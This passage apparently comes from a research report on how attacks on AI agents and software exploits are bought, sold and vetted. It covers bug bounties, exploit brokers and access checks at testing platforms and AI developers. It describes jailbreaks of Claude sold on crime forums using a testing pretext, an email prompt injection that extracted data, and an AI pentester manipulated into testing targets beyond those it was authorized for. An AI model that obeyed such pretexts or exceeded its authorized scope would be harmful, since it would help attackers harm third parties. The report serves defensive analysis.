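At launch, the program paid up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the full amount, a report also had to clearly recommend how to fix the flaw. The airline's false client, by contrast, wanted only the messages that worked.

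Because OpenAI owns the targets, it learns of an attack as soon as someone submits it. Researchers send reports through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programs, and OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams assess them. The announcement lists no other recipients and gives no publication schedule.

An attack may also involve another company's product, because agents connect to outside services. OpenAI requires testers to follow the other company's terms of service when they test connections made through MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools. In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't explain when it would tell an affected company about a flaw.

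Jailbreaks are outside the program, but OpenAI buys some of them through private contests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that made GPT-5 answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI vetted the entrants and required them to keep every prompt, response and finding confidential. The prize was at least 25 times what 0DIN lists for a jailbreak. Much of the difference is probably because the task was unusually hard, but OpenAI was also paying for confidentiality.

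In November 2026, OpenAI raised the top payout in its bug bounty to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### Trim and the underground market

In 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim went from giving away jailbreaks to marketing a service built on them. Maor (2026) describes the change in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, written for the security company Cato Networks. On March 13 Trim joined a Russian-language crime forum and posted a guide to six ways around Claude Opus's refusals. At least one used a testing pretext, with the user first posing as a legitimate auditor. Trim charged nothing for the guide, explaining that he was new to the forum and wanted to earn its members' trust. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken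 Claude Into Pentest Platform*, dates the post to March 31 but otherwise gives the same account.

Trim returned on June 21 with a product called "AI Pentest Checker", which scanned a website for weaknesses and produced a polished report in under ten minutes. It combined 14 other scanning tools with two AI models. A jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 handled the most serious weaknesses, and GLM-5, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote the reports on exploiting them.

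A customer of such a service doesn't need to know how to jailbreak a model or even how to give it a convincing pretext. The phishing service EvilTokens similarly spared its customers this work by building the pretext into its instructions. The word "pentest" could also give Trim's customers a cover story, since honest firms also sell website scans with tidy reports. But a real penetration test requires the owner's consent, and Maor doesn't mention customers having to show they had it.

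Maor calls the platform "commercially deployed", which may be too strong. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money from it. This is good evidence that he had a product to promote, but not that anyone had paid for it. He also claimed that one of his jailbreak methods worked 90% of the time, but he did so in a post meant to impress other criminals. The service used AI models to attack ordinary websites, so the models were not its targets.

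Other sellers make similar offers. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* describes discussions of alleged jailbreaks on crime forums and offers of jailbreaks for Claude models on the messaging app Telegram. On June 10, the day after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, one forum user claimed to have bypassed its system prompt. These jailbreaks may not work as claimed, because sellers have an incentive to exaggerate and cheated customers can't complain to the police.

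CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that Cato Networks traced two "uncensored" AI tools on hacking forums to well-known commercial models from xAI and the French company Mistral. Like Trim, the tools' makers seem to have been selling easy access to someone else's model without its usual restrictions. That may be a better business than selling the jailbreak text itself, which a customer could copy and the developer's next update might block.

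### Brokers and the Williams case

The trade in software exploits is older than the trade in attacks on AI systems and involves much more money. An exploit is a program or technique that uses a software flaw, for example to take control of a phone. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Bug bounties pay people to report such flaws so the maker can fix them. An exploit broker's customers usually want the flaws to stay unfixed, because a fix can make the exploit useless.

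Operation Zero, a broker based in St. Petersburg, has traded in exploits since 2021. According to The Record's *US sanctions Russian exploit broker for buying cyber tools*, it doesn't tell the affected companies about the flaws, and it lets customers use the exploits for any kind of attack, including ransomware. In September 2023 it advertised payments of up to $20 million for some phone exploits. Hackread's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Over Stolen US Cyber Tools* reports that the US Treasury said the broker had also sought ways to extract private data from users of AI applications. This is some evidence that exploit brokers are interested in AI systems, though it doesn't establish that Operation Zero has bought a prompt injection.

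One of Operation Zero's suppliers was Peter Williams, an Australian who rose to general manager of Trenchant. Trenchant, part of the American defense contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole eight exploit components from the company and sold them to Operation Zero. He copied them to a portable hard drive, removed anything that pointed to him or his employer, and signed the contracts as "John Taylor". He continued while overseeing Trenchant's investigation into the leak.

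Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the contracts. The first was for about $240,000, and another, from December 2023, was for $2 million. The broker paid part of the price after checking that the code worked, and the rest if it kept working. Williams also agreed to at least three months of support for $10,000 a month, since an update to the target software can break an exploit. The contracts were worth more than $4 million in total, and he received at least $1.3 million.

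Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on October 29, 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release, according to the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, based on Williams's own estimate. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

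On the day of the sentencing, the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. The sanctions freeze their property under US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Governments also use export controls to restrict this trade. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export rules, added systems for creating and delivering "intrusion software" to its control list. Such rules are easiest to apply to established companies selling specialized products. They would be much harder to apply to a few sentences of English written to get a refund from an AI booking agent.

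Williams knew that he was stealing and chose to sell to a Russian broker. Nobody used a testing pretext on him, so his case can't show how someone tricked into making an attack behaves. It is still useful because the court records show what happened to an attack after its seller handed it over.

### After the sale

Williams eventually recognized that a different broker, in South Korea, was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero. He then sold the Russians at least one more tool. US officials have since confirmed that Operation Zero passed some of the stolen tools on to other unauthorized users.

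At Williams's sentencing, his lawyer argued that Williams had sold only the tools he thought "least likely to create harm", and that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell them to a foreign government. The first claim is hard to test, and the second is somewhat doubtful because Operation Zero publicly advertised itself as a supplier to the Russian government. But even if both are true, Williams had little control over how the tools were used once he had sold them.

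A seller can't take back a digital file, and the buyer can copy it without the seller knowing. A contract might forbid resale, but a thief using a false name could hardly sue to enforce it. Williams still had some influence over the broker because the broker wanted updates. If he had stopped supplying them when he saw his code in South Korea, the exploit might gradually have become less useful. The freelancer would have less influence over the false client in the airline case, who already has eight messages that work. If the airline's agent changed, the client could ask someone else for more.

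Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces how an iPhone hacking kit of the same name spread among three sets of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using parts of it. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had put the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites to infect selected visitors. At the end of the year, Chinese criminals were using the full kit of 23 exploits on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency.

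Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't know how the kit spread but suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, according to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). This has led to speculation that the leak came from Williams's sales. The dates are consistent with that, but the court records don't identify the tools he sold.

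### How attacks on AI differ from software exploits

The loss of control applies to attacks on AI systems too, but other parts of the comparison are weaker. The clearest difference is the price. Operation Zero's advertised maximum of $20 million is more than 1,300 times 0DIN's top price. At least some of the broker's advertised prices are real, since Williams's $2 million contract was consistent with one of its public offers, though advertised prices can be mostly publicity.

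Phone exploits sell for more partly because few people can write good ones. Coruna needed several exploits working together to take over an iPhone. Attacks on AI agents often require no programming, and contest entrants have written thousands of them. A buyer has little reason to pay millions for something a talented non-programmer can write in an evening. A jailbreak also usually gets the buyer less than control of a phone would. Attacks on AI agents could become more expensive as companies let agents move larger sums of money, although they would still be easier to write than phone exploits.

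A phone exploit can stay useful for years, even after the maker has fixed the flaw, because many people don't install updates. One of Coruna's exploits used a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, and criminals were still using it almost two years later. But a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can update it without waiting for users to install anything. This should shorten the time an attack stays useful, which gives a buyer less reason to pay for one in advance.

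Updating a model rarely removes a weakness as cleanly as patching software does. Some of the contest attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed still worked on a newer model, so someone who could send them repeatedly might succeed. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers may also postpone updates, as phone owners do.

Software exploits and attacks on AI systems are both easy to copy, but software exploits take more skill to use. Operation Zero paid Williams for support, and whoever adapted Coruna for stealing cryptocurrency had to write new programs to go with it. An attack on an AI agent may fit in a short email, and the recipient can try it by pasting it into a chat window. They can also reword it or translate it without understanding why it works.

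This makes such attacks awkward to sell, because a buyer who has read the text already has the attack. 0DIN reduces the problem by letting researchers submit a summary first, so they know the likely price before they reveal the attack. Trim avoided it by keeping his jailbreak inside a service and letting people use the results. A freelancer who emails a client a document of working messages has no such protection and must rely on the client to pay.

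Sanctions and prosecutions are therefore likely to be less effective against the misuse of AI attacks than against exploit brokers. When single exploits cost millions of dollars, there are few serious buyers, and governments can try to identify them. Someone who wants eight attack messages for a booking agent could pay an ordinary freelance fee through an ordinary website, without a broker.

### Attacks on someone else's agent

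FIN7, the criminals who misled Claude and other models, and Trim all mainly targeted ordinary systems. None is a documented case of someone using a testing pretext to obtain attacks on another party's AI agent. The airline example combines two things that have happened separately. People and AI models have produced attacks for strangers who claimed to be testing, and attacks on AI agents have worked on systems they weren't built for.

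0DIN's purchases come closest, but they involve no deception. Its public disclosures include a prompt injection, hidden in an email, that extracted data from Le Chat, Mistral's assistant. Anyone who sells such an attack to 0DIN knows that Mozilla doesn't own the target.

A dishonest requester may not need to deceive anyone. Someone who just wants a jailbreak for a popular model can find one on a forum, download 0DIN's tests or try the wording of an old contest attack. These options are cheaper than hiring a freelancer, who might also become suspicious. Security testing will therefore probably be a rare pretext for obtaining general-purpose attacks.

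A published jailbreak is less useful to a requester who wants something from one particular company. It might get a model to describe something forbidden, but it won't necessarily get an airline's AI booking agent to approve a refund for a canceled flight. Someone would have to adapt it to the airline's rules and test the result. A thief who lacked the skill or patience could save a lot of effort by giving that job to a freelancer or an AI model and calling it a security test.

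The airline might not realize it had been attacked, because an improper refund looks much like a mistake by its agent. Other attacks can leave clearer signs: a stolen database can turn up for sale, and a hacked server may contain unfamiliar files. If the airline investigated, it would find the messages in its chat records under the names of the customers who sent them, but nothing to identify the person who wrote them. The freelancer could explain where the messages came from, but the client paid her promptly, and she has no reason to think anything went wrong.

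## What do testing platforms and tool sellers check about the customer?

Bug bounty platforms mostly take a customer's written word that it has permission for the tests it orders. They check the testers more closely. Some companies that sell automated penetration tests won't attack a website until the customer proves that it controls the site. This proof works well for ordinary websites but less well for AI agents, which often run on a domain that belongs to another company.

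### What a HackerOne customer promises

If the man in the airline example had used a bounty platform instead of hiring the freelancer himself, he would have had to accept a contract. HackerOne's *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2026), in force since May 11, let a customer use the platform only for its own business purposes and those of its affiliates. A customer that wants tests on someone else's software, service or infrastructure must ensure it has "all necessary rights and authorizations", including the right to let HackerOne's testers do the work.

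HackerOne may help write the program's rules, but the customer is solely responsible for them, including the list of systems that testers may attack. The customer also agrees to cover HackerOne's costs and losses if an outsider makes a claim over something that HackerOne or a tester did at the customer's request. If the airline sued HackerOne over the eight messages, the client would have to cover what the suit cost HackerOne.

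These clauses determine who is liable if the permission doesn't exist, but they don't prove that it does. An established company that lied could expect to be sued, but an attacker posing as a client would readily sign, especially in someone else's name.

HackerOne's terms allow it to reject a program that it reasonably objects to, after explaining the objection and working with the customer to resolve it. Its staff could use this right to stop a clumsy fraud, such as an unknown company listing a major airline's web address as its own. But the terms don't require HackerOne to investigate, and some customers run their programs themselves.

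Before HackerOne passes on a reward to a tester, the customer must supply the money and complete any "know your customer" and anti-money-laundering checks that apply. These are the identity checks that banks make on new clients, and a thief would rather avoid them. However, the terms make them a condition of paying the tester, and the customer may have read the tester's report by then. HackerOne could also confirm through them that the client is a registered company with a bank account and still not know whether any airline had hired it.

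HackerOne may do more in practice than its terms require. Its sales staff presumably talk to new customers, and most large companies own their websites. A petty thief who wants airline refunds would probably find the process too much trouble, but a patient group with money, such as FIN7, might not.

### Where this leaves the tester

A tester who believes a false customer gets little protection from the customer's promises. The customer's indemnity covers HackerOne and its officers, directors, employees and agents, and under the terms, testers are not HackerOne's employees or agents. HackerOne's *Community Member Terms and Conditions* (2026), which govern testers, exempt the company from liability for errors in a program's rules and for losses a tester suffers by relying on them. The tester can seek compensation only from the customer or another outside party who caused the harm.

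If the freelancer had met her client this way, she would have had to find and sue the man who lied to her. A safe harbor from him wouldn't have bound the airline, so it wouldn't have protected her. A tester who submits a report also grants the customer a permanent, transferable license to use and distribute it in connection with the platform's services, so he would have had those rights to her work.

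Bugcrowd divides the responsibility in a similar way. Under its *Customer Terms and Conditions* (2025), the customer authorizes Bugcrowd and its testers to try to defeat the target's security, and guarantees that it has the right to give that authorization. If anyone, including a government body, claims that the access was unauthorized, the customer must defend Bugcrowd and pay any resulting damages.

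Bugcrowd has more contact with the customer than HackerOne, which leaves the scope to the customer. A Bugcrowd manager and a project manager from the customer agree on a written brief for the testers. During those discussions, the Bugcrowd manager may notice an impostor, such as someone who requests a test of an airline's booking agent but has never worked for an airline. However, Bugcrowd's terms don't include a step in which the target's owner confirms the test.

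Bugcrowd's terms give the customer's contract with Bugcrowd priority over any conflicting terms of use that come with the target system. This clause works particularly badly for AI agents. A customer can reasonably waive terms it wrote itself, but if an outside vendor runs the customer's chatbot, the customer presumably can't waive the vendor's terms, because the vendor hasn't signed the contract.

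### Testers face closer checks

HackerOne lets testers use a pseudonym in public, but to be paid they must supply their name, address, nationality, an identity document and a photo of themselves. In 2026 it also began to require identity verification before a tester can submit a report to a bug bounty program. Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions* distinguishes this requirement from the older payment check. An outside company, Veriff, compares a photo of the tester's identity document with a selfie taken on the spot. Programs that accept reports without offering a bounty remain open to unverified testers.

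Customers can pay extra to work with testers who have passed a criminal background check. For testers in the United States, the check covers state and federal criminal records, sex offender registries and the Treasury's sanctions list. HackerOne excludes residents of 14 countries and territories, including Israel and Hong Kong, from these programs because it says such checks are illegal there.

HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) set further rules for companies that test through the platform, people working on a company's behalf and testers whom a third party pays. Each commercial account must have one to three registered owners, who must verify their identity every 12 months. The firm must give its legal name and a list of users if HackerOne asks, and must tell HackerOne when it is acting for someone else. If a customer requires background checks,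 every user on the account must pass one before taking part.

Bugcrowd invites only testers who have passed its vetting to private programs, though anyone can join the public ones. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, testers must upload a government identity document and take a live selfie before they report to most bounty programs that Bugcrowd manages.

Synack, which sells testing by a closed group of researchers, is stricter still. Its *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* describes a five-step process that has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and says that researchers' online behavior is then monitored. In a job advertisement, Synack also requires identity and background checks and excludes people who live in places it lists as under US trade restrictions, including China and Russia.

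HackerOne and Bugcrowd seem to vet testers more closely than customers, at least in their published rules. HackerOne checks the owners of a commercial testing account every year, but its customer terms don't set a schedule for checking the people who order the tests. This makes commercial sense because customers pay the fees, and many are nervous about inviting strangers to attack their systems. If a customer lies, the platform can rely on an indemnity.

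Some of the newer checks are meant to reduce spam rather than crime. Bugcrowd introduced mandatory identity verification as part of a campaign against large numbers of low-quality reports, many of them produced with AI. Making testers identify themselves stops a banned spammer from coming back under a new name.

The airline gains very little from these checks, because it is neither the customer nor the tester. Vetting testers might even help the false client slightly, by giving him a competent, honest tester who keeps the job confidential.

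### How an ownership check works

Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, sells an automated penetration tester called AWS Security Agent, which is now part of a larger product, Continuum. AWS made the tester generally available on March 31 and advertises that it works around the clock on systems in any provider's cloud or on a customer's own premises (AWS, 2026). Because AWS's own machines carry out the attack, AWS has a stronger reason than a bounty platform to find out who owns the target.

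The customer starts by entering the domain to test, such as example.com. According to AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*, the customer then usually proves ownership in one of two ways.

One method uses the domain's DNS records, the public entries that tell other computers where to find a website and its mail. AWS generates a unique code. The customer logs in to the account that manages the domain, adds the code as a text record, then returns to AWS and clicks "Verify". AWS checks that the code is in the domain's records. If the customer manages the domain through AWS under the same account, AWS can add the record itself.

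The other way is for the customer to put the code in a file at a set location on the web server. AWS then requests that file over an encrypted connection and accepts the domain as a target if the code matches.

A stranger normally can't add a DNS record to a domain or upload a file to its web server, but these checks establish less than the sellers suggest. The record shows that the customer can change the domain's settings, and the file shows that the customer can publish on the web server. An outside design agency may be able to upload a file without authority to approve an attack, and so may an intruder who has already broken in. AWS nevertheless says that uploading a file "proves ownership", reasoning that only owners and authorized administrators can do it. The DNS record is probably somewhat stronger evidence, because fewer people can usually change DNS settings.

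Aikido, a security company that sells a competing product, accepts the same two proofs, as well as a CNAME record, a DNS entry that makes one web name an alias for another. Aikido's *Domain Verification* treats any of them as confirmation that the customer owns the domain and is authorized to test the application. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* makes the same unsupported inference for another company's scanner. Aikido's instructions for its ordinary scanning features more accurately describe the methods as proving "control over DNS or hosting".

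Whoever controls a system usually also has the authority to approve tests on it, but in a large company these can be different people. An employee on the web team could complete the check for a test that management knew nothing about. NIST's written plan, signed by someone with the authority to do so, would cover this gap. A careful seller could ask for both the check and the signed plan.

In *AI Pentesting*, Sooraj Shah of Aikido argues against relying on the customer's word. Shah writes that the software must enforce authorization itself, since a product that accepts "user declarations" becomes a general attack tool. Shah also wants the software to inspect every request it sends and block any destination that isn't on the approved list, because an AI agent told to test a practice copy of a website will sometimes follow a link to the live one. Aikido benefits from this argument because it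 sells a product built to these requirements, but Shah is right that a check at the start can't stop a tool from leaving its approved targets later.

Ownership checks can also fail. Researcher Richard Fan got AWS Security Agent to test websites he didn't control, according to *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026), published by the security advisory firm IANS. Experts at IANS recommend confirming ownership again before every target and action, and placing the controls outside the AI model so that it can't bypass them.

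Some honest customers can't pass an ownership check. A consultant may have a client's signed permission to test a website but no access to its settings. AWS lets such customers open a support case and explain why they have authority to test the system. An AWS employee then has to judge the explanation, much as the freelancer had to judge her client's. The employee is in a better position to judge, because AWS can demand documents and contact the owner. However, AWS's published instructions ask only for the business purpose and a justification.

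### Agents that live at someone else's address

An ownership check depends on the system under test having an address that belongs to one company. An airline's website has such an address, but the airline's AI booking agent may not.

An airline might put a chat window on its own website while a chatbot vendor runs the agent behind it. Once the airline proves that it controls its domain, the testing tool will start sending messages to the agent on the vendor's servers, even though the vendor may not have agreed to the test. NIST's guide would call for the vendor's written consent. AWS also automatically extends a successful check to all of a domain's subdomains, such as help.example.com, but companies often point subdomains at services that someone else runs.

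According to AWS's *Enable penetration test*, customers can list domains that the tool may contact but must not attack, such as a payment company's. This works for a payment company because the tool can complete a purchase without attacking it, but it works less well for a chatbot vendor, because the attack is the text of a message that the vendor's software has to read.

The agent might also be hosted entirely on the vendor's domain, on a page the vendor set up for the airline. The airline can't add a code to the vendor's DNS records. The vendor could, but the check would then cover the whole domain, including the agents of all its other customers.

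Web developers already have this problem. In *Manual domain verification for Supabase-hosted callback domain (supabase.co)*, a post on Zoom's developer forum, a developer wanted to offer an app through Zoom's marketplace. The app ran on Supabase, which hosts databases and servers for other people's apps. The developer controlled one subdomain there but could not add a verification code to the domain that all Supabase customers share, and so had to ask Zoom for a manual review. The case involved no penetration test or AI agent, but an airline whose agent runs on a vendor's domain would be stuck in the same way.

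Hosts and testing companies can check which project a customer controls when each customer has a space that nobody else can write to. Aikido's *Supabase* describes a check specific to that host. The customer copies a code from Aikido into a small file and uploads it to public storage in their own Supabase project, where Aikido can read it. This shows control of that project only and doesn't affect other customers. Chatbot vendors could offer a similar check.

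Control of an agent is harder to verify on a shared app. If passengers reach the airline's agent through a messaging app, the domain belongs to the messaging company, and only an account name or phone number identifies the airline. A testing company could ask the airline to put a code in the account's public profile, which a stranger can't edit. Asking the agent itself to state the code would be a mistake, because an agent that needs testing for manipulation might repeat any code a stranger gave it.

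Even a perfect address check would control only where a testing tool sends its attacks. The client in the airline example could pass it honestly by running a copy of the airline's agent on his own domain, then use the eight messages wherever he liked. The check is most useful when the tool attacks a live system directly and withholds the details of how it got in, and least useful when the product is text.

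### Brute Ratel's customers

Brute Ratel is a program that red teams use to imitate an intruder. Once it runs on a computer, the operator can control that computer remotely and explore the rest of the network. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, previously worked on attack testing at the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant. In 2022 a one-year license cost $2,500 per user, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

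Nayak tried to sell only to legitimate businesses. According to Ankura (2022), buyers had to provide a company email address and pass a manual review. The checks also covered the buyer's work history, according to NetSec.news. Criminals still got the program, and there are two accounts of how.

Vitali Kremez, who ran the intelligence firm AdvIntel, said that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to obtain licenses. SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers*, Tech Newsday's *Ransomware, Hacking Groups Transition To Brute Ratel From Cobalt Strike* and Ankura all attribute the claim to him, so it appears to rest on his word alone. It is plausible, because an email address at a company's domain shows only that someone has registered the domain and set up email on it, and the price wouldn't have deterred a ransomware gang.

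Nayak instead attributed the attacks that Unit 42 had investigated to a license leaked by a customer's disgruntled employee. He said he then revoked the license. This account also comes from one person, who had an interest in blaming a customer's employee rather than his own screening. The two accounts don't conflict, since some criminals could have used the leaked license while others bought their own.

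By the end of September 2022 it hardly mattered which account was right, because anyone who obtained a cracked copy of the program could run it without Nayak's approval. Someone had uploaded a full copy to VirusTotal, a website that scans files for malware, on September 13. According to SANS, a security training organization, a Russian-speaking group then removed the license check.

Better screening of buyers might have stopped the fake companies, but it couldn't have stopped an employee of a genuine customer from leaking a license or someone else from removing the license check. Nayak could cancel a license that he knew criminals were using, but this became pointless once they had a copy without the license check.

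The Brute Ratel case shows the limits of checking that a customer is a business. FIN7 used fake companies to fool job applicants, and if Kremez was right, Conti's former members used them to fool a seller who was actively screening for criminals. Brute Ratel attacks ordinary computers, so the case is not direct evidence about AI agents.

### The HackerOne employee

In 2022 a HackerOne employee misused reports that honest testers had submitted to genuine customers. The employee reviewed incoming reports for several companies, which gave them access to the reports from April 4 to June 23, according to The Hacker News (2022). Using the name "rzlr", the employee contacted customers outside the platform and presented flaws from those reports as new discoveries, hoping for a second bounty. The Stack reports that there were seven such customers.

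One customer complained to HackerOne on June 22 about a message in intimidating language, according to TechTarget. The message described a flaw that the customer already knew about. Two testers often find the same flaw independently, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne searched its records of which employees had opened which reports, identified the employee responsible, cut off their access and dismissed them on June 30.

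The outlets all rely on HackerOne's own account, which is fairly credible on the main point because the company was admitting to a serious failure by an employee. The harm seems to have been limited, because the employee tried to sell the flaws to the affected companies. Selling them to a ransomware gang would have done more damage.

Every customer in this case had the right to order its tests, and checking customers or testers would not have helped. HackerOne caught the employee because a customer was suspicious and HackerOne kept good access records. Platforms that collect attacks on AI agents need the same records, and may need them more, because an attack on one agent can also work on others.

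### What each check establishes

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's signed promise of authorization | Who should pay if the promise is false | Whether the target owner agreed, and whether anyone can find the customer later | Accepting legal liability |
| Customer identity and anti-money-laundering checks | Who is paying | Whether that person or company may authorize the test | Paperwork and some delay |
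| Email address at a company's domain | The buyer can receive mail there | Whether the company does any real business | A few minutes, though some freelancers have no such address |
| Code in DNS records | The customer can change the domain's settings | Whether they have authority to approve a test, and whether an outside vendor runs the agent | A few minutes, or a request to another department |
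| Code in a file on the website | The customer can publish on the web server | The same, with more people able to pass | A few minutes, but sometimes impossible on a vendor's domain |
| Manual review of a customer who can't prove ownership | A reviewer found the explanation convincing | Whether the explanation is true, unless the reviewer contacts the owner | Waiting, and disclosing details of the job |
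| Tester identity check | Who the tester is | Whether the customer is honest | Giving identity documents to an outside company |
| Tester background check | The search found no disqualifying record | Crimes that nobody recorded, and future conduct | Loss of privacy, and exclusion of people in some countries |
| Records of who opens each report | Which employees saw an attack | What they did with it afterward | Very little |

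## What do AI developers check before allowing offensive work?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give vetted customers access to AI models that refuse fewer security requests. All three check who the customer is, and some of their programs also require evidence that the customer does security work for a living. The companies mostly take the customer's word that a target's owner has agreed to an attack.

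### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

On February 5, OpenAI began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its strongest model for security work at the time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find flaws in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI therefore decided to check the person making the request. Researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program.

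By April the program was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer requests. The company favored automated identity checks with clear criteria because it didn't think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

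By June, OpenAI was calling its security products Daybreak and describing Trusted Access as the system that governed them. On August 10 it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests, and it also runs screening programs that can block requests a model would have answered. When the tiers began, Blue removed the screening, while Red gave access to models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login, with normal screening and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber model. OpenAI designed this test, so the figures can't be compared with other developers' results, but they show that customers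 can get far more help with attack work through Red than through Blue.

OpenAI now describes Blue as a tier for defensive work, such as analyzing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a repair works. Individual adults and organizations can apply. Red is for advanced security assessments and research into flaws, and only businesses can apply, although OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals. Only Red reduces refusals with OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

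GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, needs a further approval on top of Red. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limited the model to a small number of customers because of concerns that it could greatly strengthen attacks.

To give an individual access to Blue, OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small login device whose secret code can't be copied off it. An organization fills in a form and completes a "Know Your Business" check through the company Persona, and OpenAI then reviews whether it is eligible and suitable. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Red customers must also use single sign-on, which lets a company control its staff's logins centrally.

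By default, customers who connect their own software to GPT-6 Cyber must also register the internet addresses that their requests come from. OpenAI's list of these addresses doesn't show what the customer plans to attack. NCC Group's authorization form lists the target's addresses as well as the tester's.

### What OpenAI counts as cyber abuse

OpenAI defines "Cyber Abuse" in its enterprise terms as any of the following:

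- unauthorized access, exploitation, or theft of credentials or data
- malware or destructive capabilities
- social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attack
- evasion, or avoiding detection
- lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others on a network
- denial of service, or making a system unavailable
- help for sanctioned entities or identified malicious actors

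The definition exempts defensive work, education, research and authorized testing, but only if the work doesn't enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorization or give practical help to abusers. Honest penetration testers use several of the listed techniques, so the definition depends heavily on whether the system's owner has given permission.

The customer guarantees that its application is accurate, takes responsibility for everything done with its approved accounts, and may not share them with outsiders. If someone misuses the accounts and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the customer must cover the cost, much as HackerOne's customers must. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund.

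The client in the airline example would almost certainly break these rules by asking for messages to obtain improper refunds. But if he told the model that the booking agent was his, OpenAI would have to discover the lie before it could enforce the rules.

### Anthropic and Google

ITPro reported that Anthropic let large companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, test its Claude Mythos model under Project Glasswing. Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program for a wider range of customers. The program had a single level of access until October 6, when Anthropic introduced the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

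| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized penetration tests, red teaming, writing exploits | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

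In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Its general usage policy still applies.

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for Defense Access also describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

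Red Team Access requires more evidence. A testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalog for finding a flaw. A company's own red team has to document the company's security program and give evidence of the team's skills, such as professional certificates. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic is right to ask for this, but it doesn't list any documents that would prove the approval.

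A smaller testing firm without the usual credentials can submit a recent contract document, test report or client reference with its application. Such evidence may show that somebody agreed to an earlier test, but not who has agreed to the next one.

Specialized Access comes closest to checking the target. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test the type of system involved, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. But authorization to test power grids in general doesn't establish that a particular grid operator has agreed to be tested.

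Approval can cover broad kinds of work. In a September email that the company Fintable made public, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told Fintable that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default on the approved account. Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards to fit the uses Fintable described in its application. The email predates the tiers.

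In July, Google limited Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners but did not publish its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). On September 2 it launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026) reports more than 650 partners and says that governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms get priority.

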